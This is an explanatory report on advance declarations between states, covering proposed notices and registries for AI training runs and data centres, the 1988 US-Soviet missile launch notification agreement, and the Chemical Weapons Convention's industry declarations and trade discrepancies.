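# Advance declaration and notification of AI activities between states

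## What is an advance declaration, and what suspicion is it meant to prevent?

An advance declaration is a state's formal statement to another state or an international body about what it owns or is about to do, made before anyone has accused it of anything. Governments have exchanged such statements about warships, missiles, chemical plants and troop exercises for roughly a century. Researchers have recently proposed the same for artificial intelligence, usually as part of an agreement to limit how far AI development may go. No AI agreement in force in December 2026 requires states to declare anything to one another.

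A data centre in northern China shows the kind of suspicion at issue. Builders began clearing land at Horinger, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the site now holds AI chips owned by the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's public directory of data centres, lists the first building as running in June 2025 and three buildings, with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, as running in August 2026. It projects 216 megawatts by the end of December 2026 and 351 by early 2028. Much of this comes from satellite photographs, which the analysts check for the coloured smears left by turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and parked cars.

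Suppose the United States and China had agreed to ban the training of AI models beyond a certain size. An American analyst with these photographs would have to decide whether Horinger was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, but the fans run in both cases. A Chinese analyst would have the same problem with Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists that site at 237 megawatts and its user as Google DeepMind, with "speculative" in brackets.

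### Why one building can do permitted and forbidden work

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those numbers, and inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Both consist mostly of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, done on AI chips that perform a great many operations at once. Engineers count the total for a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has become the standard unit for a site's capacity. Analysts give that capacity in H100-equivalents, and the Horinger site has about 81,000.

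Proposed agreements focus on training because the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to verification from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls training computation a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The institute has also published a draft treaty that would stop states from building superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The draft exists as an annotated web text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and as a revised report, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The bodies and figures in the two can differ. For instance, the web text creates an agency with a council of fifteen states, while the report starts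 with a council of two, the United States and China, each holding a veto. Scher and his co-authors say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Both versions forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At full speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents perform about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so Horinger could reach that limit in three and a half hours, or in seven hours at half speed. It could break the rule in a single day and serve customers for the rest of the year. A looser limit makes the analyst's job easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals, some of which would set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Reaching that limit would keep the whole site busy for nearly five months.

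The owner usually can't prove that its chips are used only for inference by pointing to the type of chip. MIRI notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a government that is told "we only use these for inference" still has to check. Some firms now sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably train large models badly, if at all, but a determined state might use them for training anyway.

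Satellite images do not settle the matter. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their chillers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units and fans. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, against a published figure of 300. The same study finds satellite images good for tracking construction but poor for tracking activity in a finished building, because the chips are indoors.

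Analysts can learn more from instruments closer to the facility. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter on a facility's power supply can usually distinguish a large training run from inference, because training alternates between computing and communicating about once a second. But a rival can use such a meter only if it is allowed to install one. Until then, its analysts have only a power estimate, a guess about the user, and whatever the owner chooses to say.

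### Declarations, notices, registries and benign categories

A *declaration* is any formal statement by a state of its activities, quantities or facilities. An *advance notification*, or notice, is a declaration of one planned event, sent a fixed time before the event begins. A *registry* is a standing list of declared facilities that states update at set intervals. A *benign category* is a class of activity that the parties agree beforehand to treat as permitted and unsuspicious, so they don't have to argue each case separately.

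Arms control has used all of these. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers exchanged inventories of their capital ships, which amounts to a registry, and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship. The parties to the 1991 START I treaty exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty separates peaceful nuclear technology from weapons, much as a benign category would. Scher and colleagues cite these treaties as precedents and observe that declaring the assets of concern is often a first step in restrictive treaties. They add that precedent shows a mechanism is politically possible, not that it will work for AI.

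Advance declaration rules for AI exist only as drafts. MIRI's draft would require states to register their larger chip clusters and report large training runs before they start, with exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

States can declare their activities without agreeing to limit them. Diplomats use the term *confidence-building measure* for a step that lowers mistrust by making states' conduct more predictable, without itself limiting arms. One example is the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warn each other of missile launches. The industrial declarations under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, support a ban. With AI, states could begin exchanging notices long before they agreed on what to forbid.

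*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with participants from companies, universities, government and civil society. The participants settled on crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, documents describing what a model can do, marks that identify AI-made content, joint attempts to break models, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and tests. The list was sensible for a time when people worried mostly about misused or misunderstood models. It includes neither notice of training runs nor a registry of data centres, but the paper's Cold War examples include measures similar to both, such as data exchanges on troop movements and invitations to watch military exercises that a neighbour might otherwise find threatening.

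### Mistaken accusations and pretextual ones

Two governments could look at Horinger, find no explanation for it, and both accuse China of cheating, for reasons that have little in common.

One of them may make the accusation honestly but mistakenly, because its analysts have seen a large load they cannot explain and assumed the worst. Shoker and colleagues give an example of this kind of error from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. A crew or government in that position would have acted differently if it had known more and trusted what it knew.

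The other government may instead want sanctions, an attack on the site, or a respectable way out of the treaty. Its charge is then a *pretextual accusation*, one made mainly for another purpose. Even a true charge is pretextual if the accuser would look for another should this one fail. Better information will not change the accuser's mind, but it may change the minds of allies, neutral states and the accuser's own public, whose support the accuser probably needs.

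Real cases will often involve both honest suspicion and pretext. An intelligence service may be honestly alarmed, while the minister who reads its report mainly sees a useful pretext. The distinction still matters because a measure that corrects honest mistakes may do nothing about pretexts, and could even provide material for them.

Under MIRI's draft, an accusation of unauthorised AI development could lead to military strikes. The draft presumes that any such development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Where there is credible evidence of such work, a state may take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. *If Anyone Builds It* forbids states to use these actions "as a pretext" for seizing territory, changing a regime or extracting resources, evidently in the expectation that some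 government would be tempted to.

### What a declaration could do about either

The most obvious benefit of a declaration is that it prevents surprise. If China had told the United States in 2023 that it would open a building at Horinger in mid-2025, an analyst who saw the fans turning that June would have been expecting it. The declaration would not prove anything about the work inside, but it would let the two states discuss awkward questions before anyone was alarmed. That could matter a lot between China and the United States. Scher and colleagues expect that, under schemes in which owners volunteer their chips for monitoring, each state would assume the other was hiding some, and a large unannounced building would fit that assumption.

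A declaration also gives third parties a dated statement to compare with a photograph, so they don't have to rely on an accuser's interpretation. Colossus offers a small domestic parallel, with a permit in place of a declaration. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, and aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. Because the permit specified a number, a vague complaint about a noisy site became a finding that anyone could check. The same comparison later favoured xAI, which dismantled the surplus turbines and obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October 2025 showed 12. Of a declaration's benefits, this one bears most directly on pretexts, because it reaches the people whom a dishonest accuser has to persuade. It depends on those people being able to see the declaration and caring about it.

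Finally, declaring ordinary activity makes undeclared activity easier to spot. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and intelligence services would rather not investigate each one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most existing capacity would enter a control regime through declarations, so detection could focus on whatever remained hidden. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how customs records might help with this. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared facilities can use, its declaration is incomplete.

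An undeclared site stands out only if other states can detect it, though, and small sites are hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum detectable size at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the one satellite study they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A container holding 100 H100-equivalents looks like any other air-conditioned container. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a state actively concealed it.

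### How a statement can hurt the state that makes it

One objection to advance declarations is that any of them may turn out to be wrong, and a rival can quote it. A government avoids this risk by declaring nothing.

In April 2025 Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the "steel structures" were complete at a large data centre it was building in Ajman. Satellite images from earlier that month showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists calls the announcement inaccurate and suggests that it was optimistic or strategically timed, but also allows that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The ambiguity hardly matters in a press release, but in a declaration to a hostile state it would have produced a discrepancy, meaning a difference between a declaration and another declaration, an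 observation or an inspection result. An honest rival would ask what the words meant, but one looking for a pretext would have no reason to.

Omissions cause the same trouble. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) treats a declaration as an untrusted claim that the verifier has to test, here by measuring the current a chip draws. In one experiment, the monitor had learned the electrical signature of only one of the declared kinds of work. It raised the alarm almost continuously while the chip sat idle, even though the operator had declared idling too and had not cheated.

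Even a true and complete statement can arouse suspicion if the stated purpose sounds odd. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that says it spent a billion dollars' worth of computation on weather simulations. This may be true, but the explanation raises more questions than saying nothing would have.

So a state with nothing to hide may still prefer to say little, even apart from the general reluctance to reveal national capabilities that Shoker and colleagues describe. The obvious way to avoid errors is to be vague, but the other side then loses most of the benefit. A notice of "a large training run in the spring" is unlikely to be wrong, but a rival learns almost nothing from it. If the notice also gives the starting date, the number of chips and the expected FLOP, the rival can plan around the run, but each of those figures can now be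 wrong.

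## How does the 1988 missile launch notification agreement work, and how well has it worked?

Before the United States or Russia tests a long-range nuclear missile, it tells the other when the missile should launch, from where, and where it should come down. The two governments agreed to this in 1988. They were still exchanging the notices in 2026, after their last treaty limiting nuclear arms had expired.

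Missile tests need advance notice because a test and an attack can look alike for the first few minutes. Earlier agreements covered only some launches. According to a background note published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a 1971 agreement required notice only of missiles that would fly beyond the launching state's territory toward the other side. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required both states to warn ships and aircraft away from dangerous areas, but the warning did not have to mention a missile.

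In early 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating START I, and their drafts of the treaty contained much the same rules on launch notices. In mid-May the Americans proposed signing those rules separately. According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets replied with a very similar draft, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement on 31 May. Because the agreement was separate, it did not depend on the fate of START I or of New START, the 2010 treaty that later limited the same weapons.

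### What a notice contains

The agreement has six short articles, reproduced in FAS's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). It covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The launching state must give notice at least 24 hours ahead, stating the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

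The agreement allows the notifying state to be quite imprecise about locations. For a submarine launch, the state only has to name a sea, a bay or a "quadrant" covering about a quarter of an ocean, so a rival learns very little about where the submarine is. The state must give coordinates for the impact area, but it can make that area as large as it likes.

Launches are often delayed, so a notice stays valid for four days. A launch planned for Monday can take place on Thursday without a new notice, and the state doesn't have to report a cancellation. Without this rule, bad weather at a test range could make a launch differ from its notice and put the state in breach.

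The notifying state does not have to give the type of missile, the number of warheads, the hour of launch or the reason for the test, and it does not have to report afterwards. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or shorter-range ballistic missiles, and it does not limit how many missiles either state may launch. It provides for consultations if both sides want them, but not for inspections or a body to rule on complaints. Either state can leave on 12 months' written notice.

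### How a notice travels

The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. The American center belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), staff at the American center are on duty day and night. When a notice arrives from Moscow over the secure link, they translate it at once and forward it to the agencies that need it. Because the two governments have agreed on the formats beforehand, ministers and generals don't have to approve each message or speak by telephone.

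Operators also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. Until 2023 they handled many real messages too. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START alone and received 891. Such regular use exposes faults within hours and keeps the staff practised. It also makes a message from the other side an ordinary event, which may matter most in a crisis, when an unexpected call could itself cause alarm.

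On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, and the deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. No treaty required the message, but the centre's line was already open and staffed.

Governments have had less success with channels reserved for emergencies. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that many attempts to use the military hotlines between the United States and China have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over any direct contact. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later, at a press conference.

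### Why three facts are enough

The receiving state can check a launch notice almost immediately, because its satellites and radars show where a missile started and where it is heading. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that American warning satellites apparently detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and a Scud is far smaller than an intercontinental missile. If one missile flies from the announced area towards the announced patch of ocean, the receiving state can treat it as a test. If the missile flies somewhere else, or twenty rise together, the notice is no longer reassuring.

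The other side would therefore detect a false notice, or a launch it had not been notified of, within a few minutes. So the agreement doesn't need inspectors, and the notifying state has little reason to cheat.

Sensors show a missile's path much better than its purpose, so the sender uses the notice to explain the launch before anyone has to guess. The sender gives up little by doing this, because the rival would have seen the launch anyway. But an advance date lets the rival prepare to collect data on the missile, and Alberque and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States.

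### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian and American team launched a large research rocket from Norway's Andøya range to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) dates the notice to 21 December 1994 and gives the launch window as 15 January to 10 February. The notice went to Russia's Foreign Ministry but never reached the Ministry of Defence or the radar crews, for reasons that Gottemoeller and Zhukov say are still unknown. The crews saw a rocket similar in height and speed to an American Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, and the warning system raised an alarm.

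Events further up the chain of command are less well documented. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years later, notes that Russia had never officially disclosed the details. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects rival accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the alarm reached the briefcase but says that officers lowered the alert within minutes and that it reportedly never reached the crews who launch missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that it reached Yeltsin at all.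 He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

Podvig's best argument is that Russian forces do not launch in response to a single missile, and that their standard practice is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. According to some Russian accounts, however, a lone warhead exploding at high altitude could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. This explains why the crews took one rocket seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone was close to firing back. The dramatic version also helped Yeltsin, whose army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the officers who ran the warning system, who were resisting a takeover by another branch of the forces. The lower estimates therefore seem more likely to be right, although Gottemoeller and Zhukov still say that Yeltsin considered for several minutes whether to activate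 the briefcases.

The 1988 agreement covers neither Norway nor research rockets, so the incident was not a failure of the agreement. It shows what can happen when a correct notice goes to the wrong office. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the warning would have arrived if Norway had sent it through the Russian centre, which is inside the Ministry of Defence. Even then, with a launch window of nearly four weeks, the crews would not have known which morning to expect the rocket. They would also have needed to know that it was much bigger than the rockets usually launched from Andøya.

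### Other agreements on launches and exercises

Governments have since tried several variations on the 1988 model. Most of the terms below come from Alberque and colleagues.

| Agreement | What states must announce | When | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | In use |
| US–Soviet, 1989 | One major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year | At least 14 days ahead | In force |
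| US–Russian, 2000 | Space launches and most longer-range ballistic missile launches, before and after the event | 24 hours to 30 days before the launch window | Never implemented |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed deadline | 145 states, without China |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | In force, with complaints |
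| Russia–China, 2009 | Space launches, and missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions | 24 hours to 30 days ahead | Extended to December 2030 |

The 1989 agreement came out of the same negotiations as its predecessor and uses the same centres. A summary of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* shows how modest it is: each side announces a single exercise a year. (European states also exchange notices of ordinary troop exercises, under separate rules.)

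The 2000 plan was far more ambitious. Americans and Russians would have worked together at a centre in Moscow, sharing what their warning systems detected, including launches by other countries. The centre would have had 16 American and 19 Russian staff, with another 62 Russians in support. Talks on putting the plan into practice stalled in 2001. The new Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two sides could not agree on funding, tax and legal liability. Russia then refused to start the wider launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences in Europe. Negotiators tried again under President Obama but gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

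Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The comparison partly supports this. The joint centre needed a building, a budget and a legal status, and each gave somebody a reason to stop the project, whereas the 1988 agreement needed little more than an office that already existed. But the politics also differed. The 1988 agreement was made when relations were warm, whereas the two states quarrelled about missile defence in the years after 2000, so a smaller plan might have stalled as well.

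India and Pakistan's agreement is stricter about geography, forbidding tests that fly or land close to the border. However, it doesn't cover cruise missiles, and it allows several launches in one window, which could hide an attack among tests. Each government has complained that the other failed to announce some launches.

The Russia–China agreement is unusual in allowing each side to leave some launches unannounced. Each could skip the notice for one launch in the first five years, and can now skip two a year. An unannounced launch is therefore not automatically a violation, which protects both secrecy and the agreement itself but makes a missing notice harder to interpret.

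### Did the notices survive the end of New START?

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data under it. The United States retaliated that June. It stopped sending notices about matters such as the location of missiles and launchers, and withheld flight data from its test launches, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023).

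Notices under the 1988 agreement continued. In 2023, the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* reported that Russia had promised to keep giving them, but that Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, would not say whether they would cover every test that New START had covered. In November 2024, Russia gave the United States notice before it fired an Oreshnik ballistic missile at Ukraine, according to Alberque and colleagues. The notice did nothing to restrain the attack. At most, Washington learned from it that the missile was not meant for the United States or its allies.

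New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). A month later the United States tested a Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental missile. Asked whether Washington had given notice, Ryabkov replied that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026). In August the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed that Russia notifies the United States of launches on a mutual basis (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, reports that Russian officials have restated their commitment.

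As far as outsiders can tell, the notices continued. The evidence is mostly official statements, because the governments keep the notices confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check them against launches for gaps. But each government would have had good reason to complain if the other had stopped sending notices, and neither has complained publicly.

### Have notices prevented accusations?

There is little evidence that launch notices have stopped radar crews from mistaking a test for an attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres caused the absence of accidental escalation, and they argue mainly from the contrast between 1995 and 2001. There is even less evidence that notices have stopped governments from accusing their rivals, which is a separate problem. Neither Gottemoeller and Zhukov nor Alberque and colleagues describe a case in which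 a government was ready to make a charge about a launch and dropped it because of a notice.

The evidence that both sides comply is indirect. Washington has accused Moscow of violating both New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, yet Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it began. They take the lack of accusations as a sign of compliance. Both sides probably do comply, but accusations may also be absent because the agreement limits no weapons. A breach would therefore justify very little, and a government wanting a pretext would look elsewhere.

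American behaviour in 2022 suggests that officials did not think a notice was enough in a crisis. When Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed a missile test, although it could have sent the usual notice and gone ahead. Apparently it did not want to rely on the three facts in a notice and Moscow's goodwill.

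Notices can also lead to accusations. Russia stopped sending them under the Hague Code in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not sending theirs. The Moscow Times reported in 2010 that the United States had agreed to announce most of its launches, partly to persuade Russia to resume its own notices.

A more recent dispute arose after China, which has not joined the Code, fired a submarine-launched missile into the South Pacific on 6 July 2026. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) puts the advance notice at a few hours for the United States and Japan, and about 23 hours for Australia. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2026) that launching without a regular system of notices was "irresponsible". In August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' warning in a joint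 statement (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and described the Chinese notices as voluntary, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

The critics disagreed about which rule China had ignored. Rodgers and colleagues wrote that members of the Hague Code must give 24 hours' notice. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, points out that the Code has no such deadline, although its members have privately recommended one. The 24-hour figure comes from the 1988 and 2009 agreements. A binding deadline would have reduced the argument over timing to a single number, but it would not have ended every objection. The prime minister of the Solomon Islands,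 for instance, did not want any country testing missiles in the region.

Still, a state can use a notice to defend its conduct. Rodgers and colleagues report that, at a nuclear conference in 2026, Chinese diplomats cited their notice of an earlier test, in 2024, as proof of transparency. It is hard to say whether they persuaded anyone.

### What carries over to AI training

No government has tried the 1988 model on AI, so its application here is untested. The administrative parts seem easy to copy. States could agree on a short fixed format for announcing a training run, allow for delays, and send the notice over a line that staff use every day. They could also sign the arrangement separately from any limit on AI, so that it would stay in force if the limit collapsed. The Norwegian case suggests that the notice should go straight to the intelligence analysts who watch foreign data centres.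 If a trade ministry filed it away, those analysts would be as surprised as the radar crews were.

A rival could not check a notice of an AI training run immediately, as it can with a missile launch. Satellite images cannot show whether a site like Horinger is training a model, so a rival could neither confirm that an announced run had begun nor detect an unannounced one. Missing an unannounced run is the worse problem, since the missile agreement works largely because an unannounced launch is so obvious. AI notices would need to be verified some other way, such as through inspections or the power meters that Kimpson and colleagues have simulated.

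A missile test is also over in well under an hour, after which the notice has no further use, whereas a large training run can last months. The operator may pause the run, add chips or start again, so a notice that was accurate in March could be wrong by May. But a rival has time to ask about a training run, while the crews in 1995 had only minutes to decide whether they were seeing an attack.

Finally, an AI notice would give away more than a missile notice does. Russia loses little by announcing a missile test, because US satellites would detect the launch anyway. But the United States might never learn about a training run in China unless China disclosed it. An AI notice would therefore often reveal a secret, and a government would want considerably more than predictability in return.

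## How does the chemical weapons treaty declare an industry, and what happens when the figures disagree?

From outside, a factory that makes an ingredient for cosmetics can look like one that makes an ingredient for a chemical weapon, and one factory may be able to make both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons in its 193 member states but allows ordinary chemical production and trade. To help distinguish the two, members declare their chemical plants and chemical trade every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial sites in 80 states.

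The chemical weapons treaty's declaration system is a closer precedent for AI than missile launch notifications are, because chemical work happens indoors, where satellites can't identify it. The system also produces more than 500 discrepancies a year, so it offers some evidence of what governments do when their declarations disagree.

### The three schedules and the other plants

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them, as Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which textile firms use in dyeing.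 Schedule 3 contains chemicals that could contribute to a weapon but that industry may make in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which cosmetics and cement makers use, and phosgene, which plastics makers use and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

The remaining plants make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. The OPCW calls them "other chemical production facilities", and they account for 84 per cent of declarable sites. The thresholds below come from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, as revised in 2022, and the counts come from the agency's report on 2024.

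| Group | Yearly amount that triggers a site declaration | Declarable sites | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate, stricter rules | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other plants | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

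A site that has to file a declaration does not always have to admit inspectors. For the Schedule 2 chemicals with the lowest thresholds, routine inspection starts at ten times the declarable amount (10 kilograms instead of 1, or 1 tonne instead of 100 kilograms). About half of the declarable Schedule 2 sites are below their inspection threshold. For plants making unlisted organic chemicals, inspection starts at 200 tonnes, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a guide for companies from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The two thresholds let a government keep a record of small producers without making each of them prepare for an inspection.

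Nobody has to declare a mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of a chemical in part B of Schedule 2. For part A of Schedule 2 the limit is 1 per cent, rising to as much as 10 per cent for small amounts. These rules save firms a lot of paperwork, but they cause some of the disagreements between declared trade figures.

### What is due, and when

Members report on the past year within 90 days of its end, by about the end of March, and also forecast the coming year. Forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due at least 60 days before the year begins, so the deadline for 2025 was 1 November 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities were due a month earlier, on 2 October (OPCW, 2025).

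Companies change their plans during the year. If a site plans a declarable activity that was not in the forecast, the Convention requires its government to declare the activity at least five days before it starts. This leaves the OPCW little time to react, but an inspector who later finds the new production line will also have a dated declaration made before production began.

The "other" plants do not have to forecast anything. Their governments only update the list each spring, so most of the declared industry gives no advance notice. The drafters asked for forecasts only where the chemicals themselves were a concern.

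Many governments miss the deadlines. In 2024, 26 of the 102 states that reported on the previous year did so late. The OPCW's members have responded mostly by offering help. Under a 2007 decision, a government that expects to be late should tell the OPCW as early as possible and say whether it would like assistance.

A list that governments update once a year also goes out of date. In the United States, a plant that makes less than 200 tonnes of unlisted chemicals in 2026 can file a form with BIS by 14 December to report this. Doing so may spare it an inspection in early 2027, before the annual declaration has reached The Hague.

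### One plant, from company form to inspection

Suppose a British company expects to make 3,000 tonnes of triethanolamine next year, mostly for cosmetics firms. It reports this through a secure online database to the UK National Authority, the government office responsible for the Convention. The authority then sends the national declaration to The Hague over the OPCW's encrypted system. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, the UK submitted its forecast for 2026 on 23 September 2025, more than five weeks before the deadline. The company would therefore have had to settle its own forecast by around the end of the summer.

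The declaration gives the site's name, owner, address and location. It identifies the chemical by name and by its number in a standard chemical register, and a code shows that the company will transfer the product to other firms. The authority enters the quantity as another code, B23, which means between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes.

Because the band is so wide, the company's forecast is still correct if it sells more than it expected and makes 4,000 tonnes, and a competitor who obtained the form would learn little about the company's sales. The band still separates this site from one that makes 50 tonnes, which is enough for an inspector deciding what to expect.

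In May the company wins a contract for a second Schedule 3 chemical and plans to make 100 tonnes. It tells the authority, which files the extra declaration at least five days before production starts. The following March, the authority reports what the site actually made.

The OPCW's staff then read the declaration and may ask for clarification. Members have agreed to aim to send a first reply within 90 days, even if only to explain what they are doing to find the answer. If an error or a gap leaves the staff unable to tell whether a site is open to inspection, they send a reminder after 60 days. After 90 days without a reply, they inform the Executive Council, a political body of 41 member states.

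The company may wait a long time for an inspection. Inspectors visited 10 of the 374 eligible Schedule 3 sites in 2024, and at that rate each site would be inspected about once every 37 years. For eligible Schedule 2 sites, the interval would be five or six years. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and "other" plants at random, taking previous visits into account, so the company cannot rule out an inspection.

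When inspectors visit, the company first briefs them on the site. The inspectors then check that the declaration is accurate, that the work is commercial, that nobody has diverted listed chemicals and that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024.

In 108 of those 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. They recorded "issues requiring further attention" in 11. Three inspections were unnecessary because governments had wrongly declared plants that were never subject to inspection. The OPCW nevertheless recorded no "uncertainties" in any of the 200. Incomplete declarations are therefore normal even after decades of inspections, and inspectors treat them as something to correct.

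The number of visits fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 because of the pandemic and has not recovered. Members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

### Why exports and imports fail to match

Trade figures, unlike production figures, come from two governments. Every spring each member declares how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. These are national totals, without company names or individual shipments. The OPCW compares the exporter's total with the importer's and records a transfer discrepancy if they differ by more than the declaration threshold. It also records one if a state declares trade above the threshold and its partner declares none.

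The 2019 figures below come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the 2023 figures come from the OPCW's report on 2024.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared transfers between members | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Discrepancies among these | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| States involved | 92 | 89 |

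Most sizeable transfers produce mismatched figures, and the rate hardly changed in four years. The Stimson Center found similar rates in the years before 2019. The mismatches arise partly because the Convention did not define "import" and "export". Its members agreed on definitions only in 2008, 11 years after it came into force, and those definitions are voluntary.

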